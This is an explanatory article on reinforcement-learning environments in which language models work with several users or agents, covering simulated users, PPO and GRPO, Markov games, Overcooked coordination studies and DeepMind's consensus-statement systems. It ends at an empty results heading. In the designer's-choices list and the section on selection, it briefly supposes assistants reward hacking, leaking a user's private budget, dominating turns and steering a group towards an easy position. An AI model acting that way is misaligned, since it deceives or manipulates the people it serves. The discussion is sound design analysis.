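# Training environments in which AI models work with several people or deliberate with other agents

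## What changes when a training episode has more than two participants

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method after a model has learned to predict text. They mostly train the model to work alone on a problem or talk with one person. A smaller line of research puts several people or several AI agents into the same exercise and rewards the model for what the group achieves.

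An environment is the program that presents situations to the model, responds to its actions and returns the reward. An episode is one complete run of the environment, such as a whole conversation or game, and a participant is anyone who acts during the episode. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions.

The usual formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the policy chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a reward r. The objective is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is its next message.

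### One simulated user

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight environments built around a single simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a set goal. In TravelGym, the user wants to book a trip and the policy has to draw out the user's preferences. In TelepathyGym, the user is thinking of something and the policy narrows it down with yes-or-no questions. The policy can talk to the user, search for information or submit an answer, though some environments allow only some of these actions. Fixed rules turn progress into reward. In PersuadeGym, for instance, the user starts at "strongly agree" with a claim, and the policy earns one sixth of a point for each step it moves the user towards "strongly disagree". This score relies on the simulated user's own report of its change of mind.

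The team trained two Qwen3 models (open models from Alibaba) with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning. Each episode had at most 16 turns. The smaller model's average score over all eight environments rose from 0.29 to 0.53. Much of that gain came from the five environments used in training. In SearchGym, one of the three held out of training, the score rose only from 0.856 to 0.864.

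How the team added up the scores in a conversation mattered more than how it divided credit among the turns. A plain sum counts a success in turn 10 as much as one in turn 2. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the early success counts 0.9 and the late one 0.39. Discounted scoring of this kind raised the larger model's score from 0.51 to 0.57. Rewarding only the turns that scored directly made training collapse, because a good clarifying question gets no immediate reward. This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which turn, word or participant deserves credit for a shared result.

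Whether such training carries over to people depends on how well the simulated user imitates one, and the evidence is mixed on whether simulated users are harder or easier to work with than real ones. When Qian and colleagues put human participants in the user's place, the smaller model's TelepathyGym score rose from 0.61 to 0.78, or from 25 to 32 correct guesses on 41 test items. The humans treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, while GPT-4o in the same role answered only yes, no or maybe. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in conversations about coding and mathematics. They trained a model to write as real users do, with partial effort and needs that emerge over several turns, and GPT-4o's performance as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Both results can be true, because people probably help more in a guessing game than when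 they hand over work.

Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants make worse simulated users, which is a problem for the common practice of prompting a strong assistant to play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains a simulator, first to predict the human side of logged conversations and later with reinforcement learning that rewards realistic behaviour. All three projects simulate a person talking to an assistant, but a person in a group also talks to the other people.

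### PPO and GRPO

A raw reward is a poor guide to what should change, because 0.6 may be a good score on a hard task and a bad one on an easy task. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected. They differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is commonly run on language models with a second model beside the policy. This value model learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in the text, and the advantage A is roughly the actual reward minus the predicted reward. For each token (a word or piece of a word), PPO takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and maximises the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a token with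 a positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't increase this quantity further, which limits how much one batch of lucky episodes can change the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to judge every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last. The policy attempts the same task several times, 64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*, and the average score of the attempts serves as the expectation:

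Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / (standard deviation of all the rewards)

Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a successful attempt, including the wasted ones, then receives +1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation would give advantages of about ±0.87. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

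GRPO uses less memory than PPO, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often runs with far more samples per prompt, because it evaluates each sample only against the others from the same prompt. In a group environment, each sample is an entire conversation, including every participant's messages.

### Where the assumption of one user sits

Neither formula has a term for the user, so both would work unchanged on a reward that measured the satisfaction of ten people. The assumption of a single user enters earlier, through the format of the text and the way developers obtain the reward.

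The standard chat format has three roles, which are a system message with general instructions, a user and an assistant. If Ana and Ben both write to the assistant, the developer has to paste their messages into the single user's turn with names in front. Those names are ordinary text, and the format has no separate record of who holds which authority or who may read what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, and none of the interfaces it used offered distinct roles for several end users. Some formats add a developer role, but all the end users still share the user role.

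The other place is preference training. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that maximises the average of log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected one), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, the best fit scores the blunt answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 points, for every user, including the 30%, unless the prompt gives some sign of who is asking. If annotators split evenly, the gap is zero, whether they hold strong opposing preferences or don't care which answer they get.

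An algorithm of this kind needs a single score in the end. The problem is that nobody chose how to combine the judgements, so the mix of annotators determined it. In an environment with several users, the designer has to write down an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one choice or one score.

### Many users in turn, or several at once

One approach is to train the model with a varied group of people but have it talk to them one at a time. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 personas, four for each of 32 types of hidden preference. One persona is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen and withdraws if the assistant offers advice, while other personas want practical advice at once. Claude Sonnet 4 plays every persona for up to eight rounds and scores each conversation from 0 to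 1 on how well it fits the persona's hidden preference.

Ordinary GRPO handles this population badly because it estimates the spread of rewards from a handful of attempts. Suppose four conversations with one persona score 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.52, and four with another persona of the same type score 0, 0, 1 and 1. GRPO subtracts each persona's mean and divides by that persona's standard deviation, so both sets produce advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. A meaningless difference of 0.02 gets the same weight as the difference between failure and success. Preference-batched GRPO (PB-GRPO) still subtracts each persona's mean but divides by a standard deviation pooled over all personas of the same type. The pooled value here is about 0.35, so the first persona's advantages shrink to ±0.03 and the second's grow to ±1.41.

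With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, 63.8% of conversations ended above the success threshold of 0.70, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for REINFORCE++, which pools over the whole batch regardless of preference. The ranking was the same on unseen personas. The evidence is thin because each method was trained only once and one model served as both user and judge, with no check against human ratings. Wang and colleagues list the restriction to two-person conversations, without group dynamics, as a limitation.

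Restricting each conversation to one user removes the hard part. A policy trained on the 128 personas can be a patient listener in one conversation and a practical adviser in the next. If the design student and a friend who wants a plan are in the same conversation, both read the same reply, and one that scores 0.9 with one of them may score 0.2 with the other. They also react to each other. The student may fall silent because of something her friend wrote, which lowers the assistant's reward for a turn it did not take.

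### The Markov game

The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. In the definition that Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give, a Markov game consists of

- n participants, with n greater than 1;
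- a set S of possible states;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each participant i;
- a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), that is, everyone's actions together;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each participant, where a is the joint action and s′ the state that follows;
- the discount γ.

This version lets everyone observe the full state, which is rarely true of a conversation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives the partially observable form, in which an observation function O(s) gives each participant i its own view oᵢ, and the policy πᵢ chooses an action based only on that view. Suppose Ana and Ben plan a trip with an assistant. The state holds the transcript, Ana's private budget and Ben's private dislike of connecting flights. Ana and Ben each observe the transcript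 and their own private information, but not the other's. The same theory can represent speaking in turn by giving participants an empty set of actions at any step when they are not due to speak.

Each participant i tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of its own rewards. Zhang and colleagues write this value as Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where πᵢ is the participant's own policy and π₋ᵢ represents everyone else's policies. A single agent has a best policy, but Ana's depends on what Ben and the assistant do. The usual substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no participant gains by changing only its own. A game can have several Nash equilibria.

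The reward functions determine what kind of game the participants are in. With a common reward, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, they succeed or fail together, like cooks filling the same orders. A similar approach keeps individual rewards but trains everyone on their average, (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n. Averaging is itself an aggregation rule, and it ignores how rewards are distributed, so rewards of 1 and 0 count the same as 0.5 and 0.5. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero at every step, so with two participants one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a debate with a single winner. All other games are mixed, or general-sum. Ana and Ben are in a mixed game because both prefer some trip to none but disagree about which one.

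### When the others learn too

UserRL already had two participants, the policy and the simulated user. The user's weights stayed fixed during a run, so ordinary algorithms could treat the user as part of the environment. They cannot do this once the other participants also learn.

Suppose two agents prepare a report and each must choose between researching and writing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If each researches 80% of the time, writing earns an average reward of 0.8 and researching earns 0.2, so both shift towards writing. Once both write 80% of the time, the averages are reversed and both shift back. The better action keeps changing because the other agent is also learning, even though the rules of the task stay the same. Zhang and colleagues call this non-stationarity. It violates the assumption behind convergence proofs for single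 agents, and agents that ignore it may never settle on a stable behaviour, although they often perform acceptably in practice. If they do settle, it may be on a convention that outsiders don't know, which is one reason agents trained only with copies of themselves can fail when working with a human.

PPO's value model learned its predictions from episodes with earlier versions of the partners, so they become outdated as the partners change. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing each attempt with the average of a fresh group, but the comparison is fair only if all the attempts are at the same task. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) forms each GRPO group from the different participants in one conversation, so a participant can score above average just because its role was easier.

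Each added participant makes training harder by multiplying the number of possible joint actions. Five participants with ten options each have 100,000 joint actions at every step. A frequent remedy, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is to let a central controller use everyone's observations and actions during training, while each agent acts on its own view afterwards. This helps greatly when the agents share a goal and much less when their goals differ. The other remedy is to freeze everyone except one learner, which restores a stable environment but means the learner's partners never adapt.

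### Whose wishes count, and who acts

"Multi-agent" and "multi-user" are easy to confuse. A principal is a person whose wishes the model is supposed to serve, and an agent is an AI system that acts. The number of principals and the number of agents can vary independently. An assistant that books a room for a committee whose members disagree is one agent with several principals. A program that splits one customer's research question among twenty copies of itself has several agents and one principal. If Ana and Ben each send their own assistant to negotiate, there are two agents and two principals.

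An episode can include participants who are not principals. Yang and colleagues distinguish users who have their own objectives from users whom the assistant only consults. If a colleague supplies a sales figure, for example, the reward need not include what that colleague wants.

Training with several users raises different problems from training with several agents. When an assistant serves several users, the reward is hard to define. Yang and colleagues write the assistant's task as choosing the action a that maximises w₁U₁(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), within rules about authority and confidentiality, where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i and wᵢ is that user's weight. Someone outside the training process has to supply the weights. With several agents, the reward may be clear, such as a reward for a correct answer, but it is hard to divide the credit among the agents and for each to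 learn alongside partners that keep changing.

### The designer's choices

Anyone who builds an environment like this has to make the following decisions, and the trip with Ana and Ben shows how much each one matters.

- Who takes part, and in what capacity. Ben can be a principal, or a friend whom Ana's assistant consults about flights. The participants can be people, simulated users, or copies of the policy.
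- Who observes what. If the assistant reads Ana's budget, it can find a compromise faster and it can also leak the figure to Ben.
- The order of turns. Fixed rotation gives everyone a say. Free order lets the policy learn when to keep quiet, and also lets it learn to dominate.
- When the episode ends. A limit on turns is simple. Ending at the first agreement rewards haste if Ana can be worn down.
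- What the reward measures, for whom, and when it arrives. A check of the final booking against stated limits is a verifiable reward, one that a program computes from a known standard. Whether both travellers felt fairly treated needs their own ratings or a model judge, a language model that scores the episode. Either route leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by means the designer did not intend.
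- Which participants learn. Training the assistant alone keeps Ana and Ben predictable. Training all three on a common reward may produce a smooth agreement among simulated travellers who have learned to want whatever is easiest to book.

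## Cooking with a stranger: agents trained with copies and agents trained for people

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. By 2019, self-play had produced programs that did very well against human experts at competitive games such as Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether it also prepares an agent to cooperate with people. Their environment, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, has since become a standard test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

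### The kitchen

Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, no matter who did the work. A game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with what is in front of it. The team designed most of the five kitchens to make coordination hard. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide. In another, a counter separates them and neither can make a soup alone.

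Carroll and colleagues trained one type of agent in self-play, using PPO. They trained a second type with population-based training, in which three agents learned by playing with one another and the procedure regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly different training settings. A third type learned by playing with a model of a human player, which stayed fixed while the agent learned. To build that model, the team recorded pairs of people playing together, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning, which here meant fitting a small network to predict what a person would do in each situation.

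Agents trained from the start with a competent human model often never learned to cook, because the reward was shared and they earned the same points when the model did all the cooking. In four of the five kitchens, the team therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model.

In the first test, the agents played with a stand-in for a person, a second human model that Carroll and colleagues had fitted to the half of the recorded games kept out of the agents' training. The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with partners trained the same way but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even a simple imitation of a human player. The agent trained with the first human model did much better, but it still fell short of an agent trained with the stand-in itself. This difference measures how much an inaccurate model of one's partner lowers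 the score.

For the second test, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Over all kitchens, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about once in a hundred studies if the two agents were equally good) and the agent from population-based training (p < 0.01).

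The pattern was weaker with people than with the stand-in, and it depended partly on how the team cleaned the data. They had discarded games in which the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the p-value for the comparison with self-play rose to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect shrank because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to step aside, which the stand-in could not learn to do during a game.

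### Conventions that a newcomer doesn't share

Cooperative tasks often have several solutions that work equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow aisle. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and get a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and get 0.

When a cook's partner keeps right with probability p, keeping right scores p on average and keeping left scores 1 − p. In self-play the partner is a copy, so p is also the probability that the cook itself keeps right. At p = 0.5 neither side is better. If chance pushes p up to 0.51, keeping right scores slightly more, so the cook does it more often, which increases the advantage, and p climbs towards 1. A second training run may drift to the left in the same way. Both runs end with a perfect score, and each has reached a Nash equilibrium. But the training scores don't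 show that an agent from the first run scores 0 with an agent from the second, or that it scores 0.5 with people if half of all people keep left.

Carroll and colleagues saw the same thing in a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks can circulate in either direction. The self-play agents had usually settled on one direction for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with people who came the other way until those people gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited there for a person to deliver the soup while that person was filling the bottom pot. The agent trained with the human model used both pots.

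This weakness doesn't show in competitive games, because an agent that prepares for its opponent's best reply loses nothing if the opponent plays worse. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses the move that would earn 8 points if the human also played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and they both get 1.

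### A population of partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents an alternative to gathering data on people, called Fictitious Co-Play. In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random numbers that initialise each network. Because the runs are independent, the agents can develop different conventions. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent. In the second stage, they freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

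In the aisle, half of such a population might keep left and half right. A fixed habit would then earn 0.5, while watching which way the partner moves and matching it could earn close to 1. Self-play never rewards watching the partner, because a copy's choice is already known.

The less skilled versions mattered most. Paired with a model fitted to human games, an agent trained with the full method averaged 10.6 soups per game, while one trained only with fully trained cooks averaged 4.7. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Half-trained cooks block doorways and waste time, as do people who are new to the game. People in the later human study rarely moved, which an agent trained only with experts would almost never have seen. More partners also helped up to a point. The average rose from 8.4 soups with partners from 4 training runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

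Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained in self-play, an agent from a population of 32 that learned together, or an agent trained with a human model (p below 0.001 for each). People also preferred it as a partner, though only slightly over the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). The agent trained with the human model again beat self-play, which replicated the main result of the 2019 study in a second laboratory.

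The explanation for that result became less certain. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their human model helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, since population-based training also adds variety and hadn't helped. But their population had only three agents, and agents that learn together on a common reward tend to become alike. Fictitious Co-Play shows that enough variety can work without any human data. The study can't establish that variety is better than good human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of them to build the model their agent competed against.

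Studies of this kind once required custom software for each game. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) provides a library for building grid worlds like the kitchen and a tool that turns them into browser experiments. Researchers can train agents on fast hardware, then run the same environment code in participants' browsers with any mix of people and agents. The tool handles instructions, waiting rooms, player matching and surveys. It also handles network delay, which can ruin a game that depends on timing. Each browser predicts the other player's input instead of waiting for it, and corrects the game if the prediction was wrong.

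### Simulated users and real ones

An assistant that trains with a simulated user is in a similar position to the cook. The simulated user usually stays fixed, so the two can't develop a private convention, but the assistant can still adapt to habits that people don't have. For example, if the simulated user is a chatbot instructed to play a customer, the assistant can adapt to the chatbot's habits.

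Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users' behaviour differs from people's. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. A language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas people waited for the agent to ask.

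The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. *MIMESIS* reports a larger gap, where a GPT-5.5 agent had success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as customers. It compares these with the same 63.6% for people, but Zhou and colleagues obtained that figure with GPT-5.2, so some of the difference may come from the stronger agent.

People can be easier partners than simulators, as the guessing game in UserRL showed, and an agent's low success rate with a simulator doesn't mean the simulator is realistic. Four simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with them than with people. The team attributes this to the simulators' trouble following detailed role instructions. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people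 compared with another scored 92.7. In a small trial, a prompt describing the observed differences from people made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

These participants were also playing a role, and a real customer whose booking was lost may be less patient. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also compared people with simulated users in nearly identical conversations, and found consistent differences and some similarities.

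The reward signal can also differ from people's judgments. After each conversation, people and models rated the agent. GPT-5.1 gave clearly higher marks than people for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower marks for task completion. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. An assistant trained on the check alone would get no credit for many conversations that its users were happy with. Some of these disagreements may be due to faults in the test, since later audits found errors in its tasks and scoring.

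### How the choice of simulator affects the assistant

Differences in behaviour matter for training only if they carry over to the finished assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language-model counterpart to the kitchen study. The team trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. Every simulator came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest was prompted to play a user with a given goal. A second opened each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third added personas such as an impatient user. For the fourth, the team fine-tuned the model on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Conversations ran for up to five rounds, and two judge models scored them.

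The team then paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including one fine-tuned on a later set of WildChat conversations. Any assistant scores higher with some simulators than with others, so the table gives each assistant's gain over the untrained one with the same simulator, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column comes from WildBench, which checks answers to real users' requests against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements.

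| Simulator used in training | Gain with that simulator | Gain with the later fine-tuned simulator | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 20.0 | 11.9 | 53.6% |
| Real first message | 23.5 | 13.6 | 56.6% |
| Personas | 20.7 | 15.7 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 21.6 | 21.7 | 61.5% |

All four assistants improved by about the same amount with their own training partner, so that score alone would give a developer little reason to prefer one simulator. With the unfamiliar simulator, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator kept little more than half its gain, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator kept all of it. This comparison is biased towards the fine-tuned simulator because it and the unfamiliar one learned from the same kind of data, but the test with people doesn't have that problem.

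In that test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side for at least five rounds, and chose the better reply in each round. The assistant trained with the prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit for people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted user, and both confidence intervals lie above 50%.

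As in the cooking experiments, a language model's high score with its training partner can be a poor guide to how well it works with people, and training with a model fitted to human behaviour helps, at least for a small assistant and writing tasks. The evidence comes from only one trained assistant per simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user had its largest advantage over the one trained with the prompted user in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and the difference wasn't significant in mathematics or coding. This fits the explanation from conventions, since the partner matters most where many answers could be acceptable.

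It is less clear whether variety could replace human data here, as it did in the kitchen. Personas helped on WildBench but didn't close the gap, and the test with people didn't include them. They also provide much less variety than 32 independent training runs, because a single model plays every persona with the same habits of writing. Replacing the persona simulator with a newer model of 32 billion parameters brought no significant improvement, while enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion raised the share of requirements met from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chatbot writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user.

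Their fine-tuned simulator follows a recipe close to that of UserLM-8B, the simulator from Naous and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues found UserLM-8B less similar to people on τ-bench than GPT-5.1. The two results are compatible because a τ-bench customer has to stick to a detailed script, which a small fine-tuned model does badly, while a person asking for help with a story has no script. A simulator that works for one environment may therefore be a poor choice for another.

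*MIMESIS* combines both approaches. Its simulator is trained on human conversations and also on 13 awkward behaviours found in them, such as changing the requirements along the way or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across the eight UserRL environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they also did better with each of nine simulators they had not trained with. No people took part in that comparison. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also supplies the reward. Assistants trained this way met more WildBench requirements than assistants rewarded by a separate judge model, but this is also a benchmark result.

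Every human test described here paired one person with one agent. If every member of a simulated group is a cooperative chatbot, the group may settle a disagreement before the assistant has done anything useful. The choice of simulator affects results when an assistant schedules meetings for several people. When one model plays every participant in a conversation, the participants can develop a convention that no newcomer knows.

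## Writing a statement that a divided group can endorse

The two cooks in the kitchen earned the same points for every soup, so they only had to coordinate. People who disagree about a political question have no such shared reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind built two systems that take a small group's written opinions and return a short statement meant to express what the group can agree on. In each system, one agent serves several principals of equal standing, whereas some users of an office assistant may have authority over others.

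### Drafts and predicted ratings

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and divided them into 746 groups of four or five. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate. A formula combined these predictions into a group score for each candidate, and the members saw the one with the highest score. They rated their agreement with it and its quality, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

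Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one also takes the person's own opinion as input, so the same statement can score high for Ana and low for Cai. Bakker and colleagues trained it on 10,434 pairs of statements to which the same person had given different ratings.

The team trained the statement-writing model separately. There was no collection of good consensus statements to learn from, so the team prompted the model to write some before fine-tuning it, and asked people to rate them. The team then fine-tuned the model on the statements rated highly for quality, and repeated the cycle once. It ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the drafts would take varied positions and the reward model could choose among them.

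Groups preferred the full system's statements over those from the same model given only a prompt in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants preferred the system's best statement over the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that split the group, 41% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. A version with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same data, also beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about 75% of the time.

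A statement could win such comparisons just by sounding sensible to everybody. To check, the team left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling the group. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the 7-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on the particular opinions that went into them. The gap is modest, perhaps because excluded members often had someone like-minded in the group.

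### Turning three people's ratings into one choice

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai would rate three drafts about speed limits as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present limits | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| B: keep most limits, lower them near schools | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| C: lower the limits everywhere | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 1 |

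The group gets A if the draft with the highest total rating wins. It also gets A if a majority vote decides between each pair of drafts, since Ana and Ben both prefer A to either alternative. A rule that maximises the lowest rating selects B, because B is the only draft that nobody strongly rejects.

Bakker and colleagues treat the sum and the lowest rating as two ends of a single family of formulas:

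W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α, which is zero or more, sets how much the formula penalises inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which ranks the drafts in the same order as the sum. As α grows, the lowest rating counts for more, and in the limit only that rating matters. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. With the ratings in the table, the winner changes from A to B when α reaches about 0.4.

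In the experiment, however, the choice of formula made no measurable difference. The team selected statements by the average, the geometric mean or the lowest predicted rating, but when people rated the results, no formula beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. Bakker and colleagues attribute this partly to the statements with the highest predicted average, which already pleased the strongest dissenters more than other models' statements did. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar, since they all came from one model that had read the same opinions. They probably differed far less than A, B and C do.

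An average also assumes that Ana's 9 and Cai's 9 express equally strong feelings, which nobody can check. A ranking doesn't need this assumption, since it records only that Cai prefers C to B and B to A. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists this assumption as a weakness of summed scores and adds that people can exploit such scores by exaggerating. The second DeepMind system uses rankings.

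### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
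2. The 70-billion-parameter model writes 16 drafts. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner of this simulated election. The system repeats the process to get several statements.
3. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
5. The model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner. A second simulated election and a second real vote follow.
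6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to one another. Mediators call this arrangement a caucus, because the mediator deals with each party in private.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. A draft wins if it beats every other draft in a head-to-head majority vote. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of a draft doesn't split that draft's support, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts.

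Tessler and colleagues trained both models on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. They trained the writer on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the reward model on the members' rankings. The fine-tuned Chinchilla models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted for the task. When the team removed parts of the system one by one, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the groups' approval.

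### Selection instead of reinforcement learning

In both systems, the writer learned by imitating good statements, and the reward model only chose among finished drafts. Neither used full reinforcement learning, in which the state would be the opinions, drafts and critiques so far, the action the next draft, and the reward the group's approval at the end. Bakker and colleagues cite evidence that choosing the best of several samples can work as well as reinforcement learning. Choosing among samples also let them change the aggregation rule without retraining the writer.

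The first draft therefore gets no credit for what happens later. A clumsy draft may provoke informative critiques that lead to an excellent final statement, but nothing in the training encourages the model to write such a draft. Reinforcement learning over the whole exchange could teach it to do so, but could equally teach it to open with a draft that steers the group towards whatever position is easiest to endorse.

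Selection also limits reward hacking. Choosing among 16 drafts can exploit a mistake in the reward model only if one of the drafts happens to trigger it. With reinforcement learning, the writer could learn over many updates to trigger the mistake every time. The people voting in steps 3 and 5 would catch some of these cases, but only if they also saw a better draft.

### Results with human groups

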